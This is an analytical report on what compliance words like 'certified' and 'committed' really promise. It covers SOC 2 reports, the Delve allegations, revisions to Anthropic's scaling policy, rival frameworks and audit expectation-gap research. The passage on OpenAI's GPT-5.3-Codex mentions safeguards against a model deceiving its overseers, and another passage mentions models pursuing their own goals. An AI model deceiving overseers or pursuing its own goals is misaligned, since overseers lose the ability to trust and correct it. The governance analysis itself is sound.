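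The New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (December 2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints, and had received only two about these tools in the law's first two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

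The state's auditors faced the same uncertainty as the students about which tools the law covers, so the 17 cases of noncompliance they found are only "possible" ones. Even so, city officials had found only 1 case among the same 32 companies, which makes a clean record with the city weak evidence that a company had complied.

### SOC 2 reports

Many AI vendors, including Anthropic, rely on SOC 2 reports, which predate the current wave of AI. Under this scheme, run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), an accountant examines the controls a company uses to protect its systems and customers' data. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

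There are two types of report. Suppose a software vendor promises to delete a customer's data when the customer leaves. For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the deletion procedure is suitable and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the procedure worked over a period of months, perhaps by picking several customers who left and checking their deletion records. If no customers left during that period, the accountant writes that they could not test the procedure.

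SOC 2's formal requirements are demanding. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, a SOC 2 engagement gives the same level of assurance as a financial statement audit, and only a certified public accountant (CPA) working under recognised attestation standards can perform it. The CPA issues a report with an opinion, which may be qualified. A Type II report also lists the tests and any exceptions the CPA found.

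People nevertheless call a SOC 2 report a certification. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a security research firm's account of the dispute described below, refers to "SOC 2 and ISO 27001 compliance certifications". The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines certification so broadly that the word is not absurd here, but the word suggests a simple pass. A SOC 2 report can contain a qualified opinion and a dozen exceptions, and a buyer who hears "SOC 2 certified" may not think to ask about them.

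Accountants worried about the quality of SOC reports before the best-known dispute of 2026 began. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned about firms that signed large numbers of reports, often within days or weeks. It advised accountants who take referrals from software platforms to watch for conflicts of interest, since agreeing to an unrealistic deadline could call their independence into question.

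### The allegations against Delve

The start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations, and advertises AI as the reason it is fast. Investors had valued it at $300 million. In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused the company of supplying hundreds of clients with fabricated evidence and ready-written audit conclusions, which willing audit firms then signed. The writer claimed to work for a former client and to have investigated with people at other clients.

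In a SOC 2 report, the company under examination describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant chooses the tests, reports what they showed and writes the opinion. This division keeps a company, or a consultant working for it, from evaluating its own work.

The accusation rests largely on leaked files, including 494 SOC 2 reports. deepdelver searched the reports for particular sentences and found the same awkward line about security software in 493 of them. This alone proves little. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* points out that companies on such platforms usually adopt a standard set of controls, so their reports will share much of their structure and language.

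The test results are harder to explain. According to deepdelver, all 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the accountant could not test the same four controls. The reason given for three of them was that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. The fourth control was that the company held insurance against cyberattacks. The reports stated that this could not be tested because there had been no cyber incidents, although an accountant could check by asking to see the policy. The conclusion about security incidents was missing the same word in all 259 reports.

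Somebody almost certainly copied these results from a template, because coincidence is not a plausible explanation. If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 would lose none is about two in a million (0.95^259). Even at 99% each, the chance is only about 7%.

Delve says in its defence that it gives clients a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls themselves and issue the final report. Its chief executive had earlier described the leaked documents as drafts. Putting placeholder results in a draft would be bad practice, but harmless if an auditor later replaced them with real ones. According to deepdelver, the auditors signed what they received, and some drafts contained a favourable opinion before the client had described its system. The best way to establish whether the auditors did their own testing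 would be to compare the drafts with the final signed reports and the auditors' own test records.

deepdelver also gives a first-hand account. The writer's company accepted invented minutes of board meetings and passed its examination, and Delve marked security checks as complete for employees who had never done them. This is direct testimony, but it comes from an anonymous former client with a grievance who admits that the company knowingly gave its own customers false answers. Delve replies that its minutes and policies are templates for clients to correct. On this point both accounts could be partly true, since a client in a hurry can turn a template into false evidence by clicking "accept".

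Delve still denies that it fakes evidence or signs audit reports. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers, conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and offered free re-audits. Delve also removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that interacted with audits. These are sensible steps for a company with a quality problem, and they do not amount to an admission of fraud. Kaushik acknowledged that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's own, and alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen the data. If that is true, the attacker may have committed a crime, but the attacker's motive does not affect whether 259 reports contain the same results.

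In April, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve, which it had backed. In May, the AICPA issued guidance on SOC 2 to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*.

The dispute also reached the courts indirectly. At the end of March 2026, Mercor, which hires contractors to help train AI models, disclosed a data breach involving LiteLLM, software made by BerriAI. Contractors sued within days. Compliancehub.wiki describes the earliest suit as targeting Mercor alone, but a news report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle describes another that also names BerriAI and Delve, on the basis that Delve had "certified" BerriAI's compliance with industry standards. Delve says it certifies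 nobody, so the meaning of that word could matter to the case. As of April 2026, the allegations of fabricated reports remained unproven.

IANS warns that if the reports are flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them. Those companies would have had difficulty noticing a problem. Each report had the expected sections, an opinion and a list of tests, and the repetition became obvious only when somebody had hundreds to compare. deepdelver recalls that quite a few large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the records behind it, such as the results of a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. deepdelver's company had never commissioned one, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up.

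## "Committed" in AI company safety frameworks

Even an auditor can check only whether a company has followed its release procedure in the past, so someone who reads a commitment to follow it in the future has to judge how likely the company is to keep its word.

The strength of a commitment depends largely on its terms, which a buyer can't learn from the word "committed". Suppose a vendor commits to withdrawing its chatbot if tests show that it gives dangerous medical advice. A buyer would want to know who chooses the tests, whether any customers are exempt, who can rewrite the policy, and whether anyone outside the company would hear about a breach.

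AI companies make their main promises about severe risks in safety frameworks, published policies on how they will identify and manage those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the easiest to study because Anthropic has published nine versions since September 2023 and keeps a log of the changes.

### What would count as breaking a promise

Companies describe their intentions with several verbs, which differ mainly in what the company would have to do to break its word. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has examples of each.

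| Wording | Example from version 3.4 | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| "Commit to" | Protecting staff who report breaches of the policy | Retaliating against someone who reported a breach |
| "Will" | Publishing a risk report every three to six months | Letting seven months pass without a report |
| "Aim to" | Keeping redactions in public reports to a minimum | Making no real effort to limit them |
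| "Expect to" | Continuing to meet its own recommended standard on simpler chemical and biological weapons | Not believing this when it published the policy |
| "Recommend" | Advice that developers have strong arguments for the safety of their models | Nothing, since a company can ignore its own advice without breaking a promise |

"Commit to" and "will" are close in meaning. Anthropic opens its list of governance measures with "we commit to" and then uses "will" for nearly every item. The main difference is that a company that writes "commit" invites others to hold it to the promise, while "will" can also be an ordinary prediction.

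The drop from "will" to "aim to" is much larger. A company that aims to minimise redactions can black out half a report and still keep its word, provided it tried, and outsiders can't easily measure how hard it tried. "Expect to" is weaker again because it is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without the company breaking a promise.

Companies also combine strong and weak verbs. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Despite the word "will", Anthropic promises only to try. To show a breach, a critic would need to know why the company changed a goal and how hard it had worked on the original.

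### The promise in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic first made this commitment in 2023, and version 2.2 was the last to describe the policy this way.

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. All of Anthropic's models started at the second level, ASL-2. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Anthropic would test each notably more capable model and, if it could not show that the model was well below the threshold, would treat the model as having crossed it.

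If the safeguards were not ready, the policy also allowed Anthropic to use interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. If none did, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete its weights if the problem was the risk of theft. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. With access to the company's records, an outsider could have checked whether Anthropic had kept most of these promises.

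The commitment had two exceptions that its opening lines don't mention. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether an interim measure was good enough. They were unlikely to be strict when that could delay their own product, though they had to share their plan with the board.

The other was in a footnote twelve pages later. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. Someone who read only the summary would have thought the commitment held regardless of what other companies did.

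Anthropic could also make the promise easier to keep without renaming it. ASL-3 security was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers who might steal a model's weights. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy applied this standard to all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

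Anthropic argued that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little risk. This may be correct, but a customer who knew only that Anthropic had committed to "ASL-3 security" would not have noticed that the standard had narrowed just before the company had to meet it.

### The rewrite of February 2026

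Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry recommendations by example and by lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Later versions, up to 3.4, keep this division.

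Anthropic presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its influence. The company acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" and said it wanted to prepare for it.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave an ambiguous result. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company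 to implement alone. Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND, which had described the highest level on its security scale as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Admitting that a promise has become too hard to keep is more honest than quietly weakening what it requires. However, people value commitments mostly because they hold when keeping them becomes expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before keeping it had become expensive. By the company's account, the old wording had also worked. Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous content "in order to comply" with ASL-3, and found the cost reasonable.

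The table compares the terms of the two policies.

| Term | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Company plans, regular risk reports and governance measures |
| Condition for holding back a model | Anthropic cannot show that the model is below a threshold, and the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its relevant rivals are demonstrably safe |
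| Exception | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival skips them | Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet its industry recommendations |
| Who may amend it | The board, after consulting an outside trust | The same |
| Public notice of breaches | Anthropic will periodically release information on reported breaches | Anthropic may give notice of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk |

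The rewrite also shifted part of the burden of proof. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was below a threshold, so doubt counted against the company. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research is met "if we determine" that certain things are true, so doubt no longer has an automatic effect. Anthropic still advises the industry to require strong arguments for safety, but it puts that advice in the column of measures it has not promised to follow.

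Anthropic dropped one threshold as it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold for automated research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, according to the company's log of updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 appeared two weeks later without that threshold.

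If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. The company had already promised to write such reports for its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months, regardless of what its models can do. Anthropic has thus made stronger promises to describe its safeguards, though it gave up its promise to have adequate ones.

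### "We will" in the plans and the roadmap

The plans in version 3.4 become less specific about results as the danger increases. For chemical and biological weapons that do not require new science, Anthropic will maintain or improve its current protections and expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to the industry. For novel weapons, it will extend those protections to more uses but does not say it expects to meet the recommended standard, which would probably include much stronger security against well-resourced attackers. For automated AI research, Anthropic "broadly" expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, which a company could do with few precautions if its competitors were careless.

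Anthropic also uses "we will" for several items under automated research. It says it will "resource and complete" ambitious security research projects ("moonshots"), keep central records of all critical AI development, and build an internal team and tools that find weaknesses better than the paid outsiders in its bug bounty programme. By wording alone, these items belong in the second row of the table of verbs.

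But the same items appear as goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document that the company can revise. Anthropic's policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and its announcement called them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". So a reader who finds "we will" in the policy has to check whether the sentence summarises a rule or a roadmap goal. Anthropic makes the two harder to tell apart by writing in a footnote that the whole column of plans "summarizes commitments".

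A nonbinding goal can still be a good guide to what a company will do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, the company met its goal of outperforming the bug bounty. When it set the goal in February, it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. The company built an automated system to find ways around its filters and compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September.

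The company chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result, so this is a first-party claim. It is also more specific than most of the commitments in the policy, because it has a date and a measure of success. The roadmap's goal for the moonshot projects, to launch them, was easier to meet. Anthropic reported in April that it had done so, then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects under way. It could therefore record a success while the projects were still some way from "complete", the word used in the policy.

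### If competitors act differently

Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances, which it lists in an appendix on competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

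If instead there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These scenarios leave out the most familiar kind of race, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies then, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors are not all safe. Anthropic also decides which scenario it is in, and warns that it will often lack the information to make that judgment.

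In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is also its threshold for counting a model as highly capable. If it expects to have such a model imminently, half of the appendix's first condition is already true. The other half would require clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else are well behind.

Version 3.1, published in April, added that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic was always free to pause, so the new wording indicates the company's attitude but adds no obligation.

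OpenAI and Google have similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This clause resembles the footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2 but has more conditions.

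Google DeepMind was already closer to Anthropic's later position a year before Anthropic adopted it. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Each clause is reasonable by itself, since a company that is cautious alone may achieve little, but together the clauses commit companies to less than they appear to. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may lower its own in response, and a third can then cite both. All three could end up with weaker safeguards, and the second and third could truthfully say that they had followed their frameworks. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this decline, but it doesn't ensure safety if the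 rival is careless.

### Who interprets the words

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as having high capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required. The group said a model at that level needed safeguards against its own possible misbehaviour, such as deceiving its overseers, as well as against malicious users.

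OpenAI denied breaking its commitments. It argued that the extra protection was necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore partly about what the model could do and partly about whether the promise depended on one condition or both.

OpenAI may have meant the narrower reading all along. But it wrote the sentence, was the first to decide what it meant, and benefited from that reading. Anthropic openly gives itself a similar power. Under version 2.2 of its policy, where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the text later. Under version 3.4, the officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Someone has to interpret the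 policy, since no policy can cover every case, but an outsider who alleges a breach may be told there was none because the company reads the clause differently.

### Breaches and amendments

The best public record of a company breaking its own framework comes from the company. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four places where it had fallen short of what it called "the full letter" of the requirements:

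- It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy.
- It left some basic techniques out of its tests, so they might have understated what its models could do.
- In one area, it did not design its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and the first hardly affects safety. The omitted techniques matter more, because a company that tests a model incompletely may miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic could identify these lapses because its first policy was so exact; a promise only to test "regularly" would not have set a deadline.

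The consequences were mild. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and dropped the fixed safety margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both policy changes have sensible justifications, but each loosened a requirement the company had missed. Anthropic also improved its tracking of compliance.

Anthropic can amend the policy without the consent of anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Since version 3.2, the trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, but it cannot veto policy changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the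 company's share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic amended its framework five times between February and July 2026, counting version 3.0. Most of the later changes were small, and some made the rules stricter. Version 3.4, for example, requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public risk report. But it also relaxed a rule about who sees the complete reports. Before July, all staff with ordinary security clearance would see them. Now Anthropic has to share them with only 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It had earlier relied on the wide readership as a check, because employees who saw the full report could object if the public version was misleading. The 200 employees can still object, but they are a smaller and perhaps more senior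 group.

Anthropic publishes each new version of its safety framework no later than the day it takes effect, and its log lists most of the changes and the reasons for them. Readers can therefore find out that a promise has changed, which is more than most companies offer, but they have no right to advance warning. A customer who chose Anthropic in 2025 because of its commitment not to deploy without safeguards could only take its business elsewhere when the company replaced that commitment.

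A buyer can avoid some of this by putting the promise in a contract, which the vendor normally can't change alone. The buyer would need to name the version of the framework and say what happens if the vendor changes it. A clause such as "The supplier will follow its safety framework" would give the buyer little protection, because the vendor could amend the framework the next day.

### Did readers misunderstand the early policy?

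Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, has argued that people took its early versions to be more binding than they were, which in financial audit terms is an expectation gap. He accepts that Anthropic bears at least some of the responsibility for this.

The policy's text supports his account well. Anthropic always called the policy a work in progress and reserved the right to amend it, and by 2025 it included an explicit clause about careless competitors. A careful reader of version 2.2 would have known that the company could lower its safeguards without violating the policy.

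Critics can reply that the people who took the policy as binding had read it correctly. It would be hard to word a promise more strongly than "A public commitment not to train or deploy", which appeared at the top of the document. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, reads the first version the same way. Its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reports that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. If this was a misunderstanding, specialists who read such policies professionally shared it with casual readers.

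Anthropic's own account also supports the critics. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. This makes the old promise sound firmer than it was, because it omits the footnote that allowed lower safeguards if a rival had none. It is understandable that outsiders thought the policy was unconditional, since Anthropic itself described it that way when replacing it.

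Karnofsky and the critics may disagree more about what a commitment is than about the text. One view is that a company makes a commitment when it adopts a policy it sincerely intends to follow and will revise openly if circumstances change. The other is that a promise the company can withdraw at will is only a plan. Anthropic now uses "plan" for much of what it used to call a commitment, which at least makes confusion less likely.

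The original wording mattered beyond Anthropic's customers. GovAI notes that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California and New York and for EU rules on AI. Legislators could point to companies that already claimed to do what the law would require. Those laws can also attach penalties to some statements that were once voluntary.

### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing, reporting of capabilities and protection of model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 of the companies on whether public evidence showed they had met each item.

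The average company scored slightly more than half, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for model weight security was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50%.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised security measures. The company may have had strong security and kept the details private to avoid helping attackers. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how they behave. A low score is still a problem for buyers who want to rely on the commitment, because they have to work from the same public evidence.

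At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos rated the frameworks of the twelve companies that had done so, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the best framework could have improved considerably by borrowing from competitors.

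This rating measures the quality of the documents, not whether anyone follows them, so a company could earn a high score with a demanding framework that it ignored. Under the White House scoring, which measures whether companies did what they promised, a company becomes more likely to score well if it replaces a hard promise with an easy one. A reader needs both kinds of score to see how much a company has promised and how much of that it has done. Both studies predate Anthropic's rewrite, so neither shows how the current policy would score.

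Companies' own summaries are less informative. On a page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes "how we are meeting and working towards our voluntary commitments". That phrase could describe a promise the company has kept or one it has barely started on. A list showing the status of each commitment, like the one Anthropic keeps for its roadmap goals, would be more useful.

### What Anthropic told investors

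Anthropic described the same subject to investors when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. Companies must tell investors what could go wrong, and Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. SpaceX, which also makes AI models, had 38 pages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

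Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to implement adequate safety measures, which could lead to safety incidents, regulation and damage to its reputation. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, the company had promised to stop training and deploying models in that situation until the safeguards caught up. An investor who remembered that promise might wonder how the models could get ahead of the safeguards. Under version 3.4 they plausibly could, because Anthropic has promised to hold back only in limited circumstances.

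The warning does not prove that Anthropic intends to go ahead without safeguards. Companies include remote possibilities in these filings, partly to protect themselves, and even a company with a strict policy might fail to follow it or notice a danger too late. But a customer who reads in the policy that Anthropic "will maintain or improve" its protections is likely to feel reassured, while an investor who reads the filing learns that the protections may be inadequate. Both statements can be true, and a careful buyer should read the filing, because the company wrote it for people who might lose money.

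Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that any slowdown would have to apply across the industry. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The second point gained some support a month later, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as voluntary. It was modest, but more than the company had led its investors to expect.

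## How readers of audit reports misread them

To settle whether readers misunderstood Anthropic's early safety policy, someone would have to ask them what they thought it promised. Accounting researchers have asked people who rely on audits similar questions since the 1970s. They have also run experiments that vary a report's wording and measure how much readers trust the information it covers. Almost all of this work is about company accounts and sustainability reports, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

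### What surveys have found

In 1989, Porter asked financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand about 30 duties that auditors might have. According to Quick, 50% of the expectation gap came from deficient standards, 34% from unreasonable expectations, and 16% from work that people thought auditors did badly. Even if education had removed every unreasonable expectation, two-thirds of the gap would have remained.

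Later surveys gave different proportions. In 2004, Porter and Gowthorpe found that deficient standards were still the largest component of the gap in New Zealand, while unreasonable expectations were the largest in the UK. By 2012, Porter and two other colleagues put the whole gap at 40% wider in New Zealand. The original shares are therefore a poor guide to other countries, and an even poorer one to other kinds of audit.

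*Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), published by the accountants' professional body ACCA, reports a much larger survey, of 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries. Respondents chose among four descriptions of what an auditor does. Only 34% chose the correct one, that an auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts give a true and fair view and are free of material mistakes. The share was highest in Greece, at 48%. In the UK it was 25%, the same as random guessing would produce.

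These figures may slightly overstate the public's ignorance. In all three wrong answers, the auditor "verifies" something, and in one it is that the accounts contain no material mistakes. Someone who chose that answer understood that auditors look only for errors that matter, but mistook an opinion for a verification. That person still misjudged how much an audit establishes, but by less than someone who believes that auditors check every figure.

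ACCA also asked whether no companies would fail if auditors did their job as they should, and 55% said yes. In Malaysia 75% said yes, while most people in Canada and New Zealand said no. ACCA takes a yes to mean that the person thinks existing auditing standards would prevent failures if auditors followed them. But "their job as they should" could also mean the job the person thinks auditors ought to have, so some of the 55% may have been expressing a wish. Dennis found the same ambiguity in the word "expectation". When ACCA asked about wishes directly, 70% wanted audit to evolve to prevent company failures, and 35% expected auditors always to detect and report any fraud.

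Fraud is also the most common source of disagreement in the 88 survey studies that Quick reviewed. In a 1994 American survey, 71% of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material misstatement due to fraud, and 47% wanted the same for honest errors. No auditor can offer either, since even reasonable assurance leaves some risk.

The studies in Quick's review mostly show that outsiders, including investors, bankers, judges and jurors, expect more of auditors than auditors expect of themselves. People who work closer to the accounts tend to agree more with auditors. In Ghana, company accountants held views similar to auditors', and Dutch business managers were less likely than bankers to think that auditors did their existing duties badly. A study in Singapore found the difference in expectations mainly among people with little business experience and no university degree.

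However, readers do not always trust too much. In an Australian study of reports on financial forecasts, shareholders thought the forecasts less reliable than the auditors did. Some readers also misjudge what the auditor covered. When Bedard and colleagues surveyed American investors in 2012, many believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they had not. Professional investors were better than amateurs at identifying which parts were audited, but many also made mistakes.

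Quick warns that many of the 88 studies appeared in lesser journals and used weaker methods on average. The same broad pattern has appeared in enough countries that it is probably real, but the size of the gap in any one study is less reliable.

### Which differences in wording readers notice

Surveys can show what people expect of auditors in general, but researchers have to give similar readers different reports to find out how the wording affects them. The difference they have studied most is between reasonable assurance and limited assurance, which uses the negative conclusion that "nothing has come to our attention".

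In an early experiment, *Understanding assurance services reports*, Roebuck, Simnett and Ho gave shareholders reports that covered either past information or forecasts, and that described either more or less work by the practitioner. The shareholders took more assurance from the reports on past information, which is sensible because forecasts can't yet be checked against what happens. But the amount of work described did not affect how much assurance they perceived.

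Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, then tested four kinds of report on 792 shareholders. Practitioners around the world were already using all four to give moderate assurance (roughly what accountants now call limited assurance) on environmental and sustainability reports:

- an opinion on the procedures the practitioner carried out
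- a negative conclusion
- a positive conclusion
- a positive conclusion with a paragraph about its limitations.

Shareholders generally saw these reports as giving less assurance than a traditional high-assurance report, so they understood the difference to some extent. But only one of the six possible pairs of the four formats differed significantly. Readers took more assurance from an opinion on procedures than from a positive conclusion with a limitations paragraph. They drew no significant distinction between the positive and negative conclusions, although accountants now use this difference in form to mark the two levels of assurance.

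Readers may need an explicit comparison to tell levels of assurance apart. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave people either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Half of the versions included statements comparing the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of engagement. Without these statements, readers could not tell the two levels apart. The lack of a comparison may also explain why describing the work had no effect on the shareholders in the experiment by Roebuck and colleagues. Someone who reads that a practitioner interviewed managers and compared some totals cannot tell from this that a fuller check would have included visits to the factories.

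Even when readers can see the comparison, they may not adjust their confidence enough. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 MBA students, as stand-ins for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors. All of them read about a fictional electronics manufacturer that had beaten its target for using less fresh water. They also read an auditor's report that gave either limited or reasonable assurance, then rated on 11-point scales how confident they were that the water information was fairly stated, accurate and complete.

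The students trusted the information less when it had only limited assurance, but the auditors' trust fell further. The students were significantly more confident than the auditors in the limited assurance condition, while the two groups did not differ significantly in the other condition. So the students knew that limited assurance was the lower level but underestimated how much lower it was.

Bhaskar and colleagues made the wording hard to overlook. Their limited assurance report stated that a review is substantially less in scope than an examination, and participants had to answer questions about the report correctly before continuing. An investor who skims a real report faces no such test, so the gap could well be larger outside the laboratory. But the statistical evidence is fairly modest. The key result, that the gap depends on the level of assurance, has a p-value of 0.042 on a one-tailed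 test, which would be about 0.08 on the more common two-tailed test. The researchers had predicted the direction, which is the usual justification for a one-tailed test, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the result.

The students also tended to think better of managers who had chosen reasonable assurance, though the effect was only marginally significant. The auditors did not, perhaps because they knew that limited assurance is a very common choice. A company that pays for a stronger check may therefore lead some readers to think better of its managers as well as to trust its figures more. Participants were about equally confident in the water information whether they saw the company's report described by a list of six topics aimed at investors or a list of 28 aimed at a wider audience.

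Other experiments have given conflicting results. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) showed 436 American investors either limited or reasonable assurance on a company's sustainability information in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*. The level made no difference when a single report combined this with the assurance on the financial accounts. When the sustainability assurance report was separate, participants found the information more credible, and made higher investment judgements, if the assurance was *limited*. An earlier conference version, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017), also reported that participants thought the limited report conveyed more assurance than the reasonable one.

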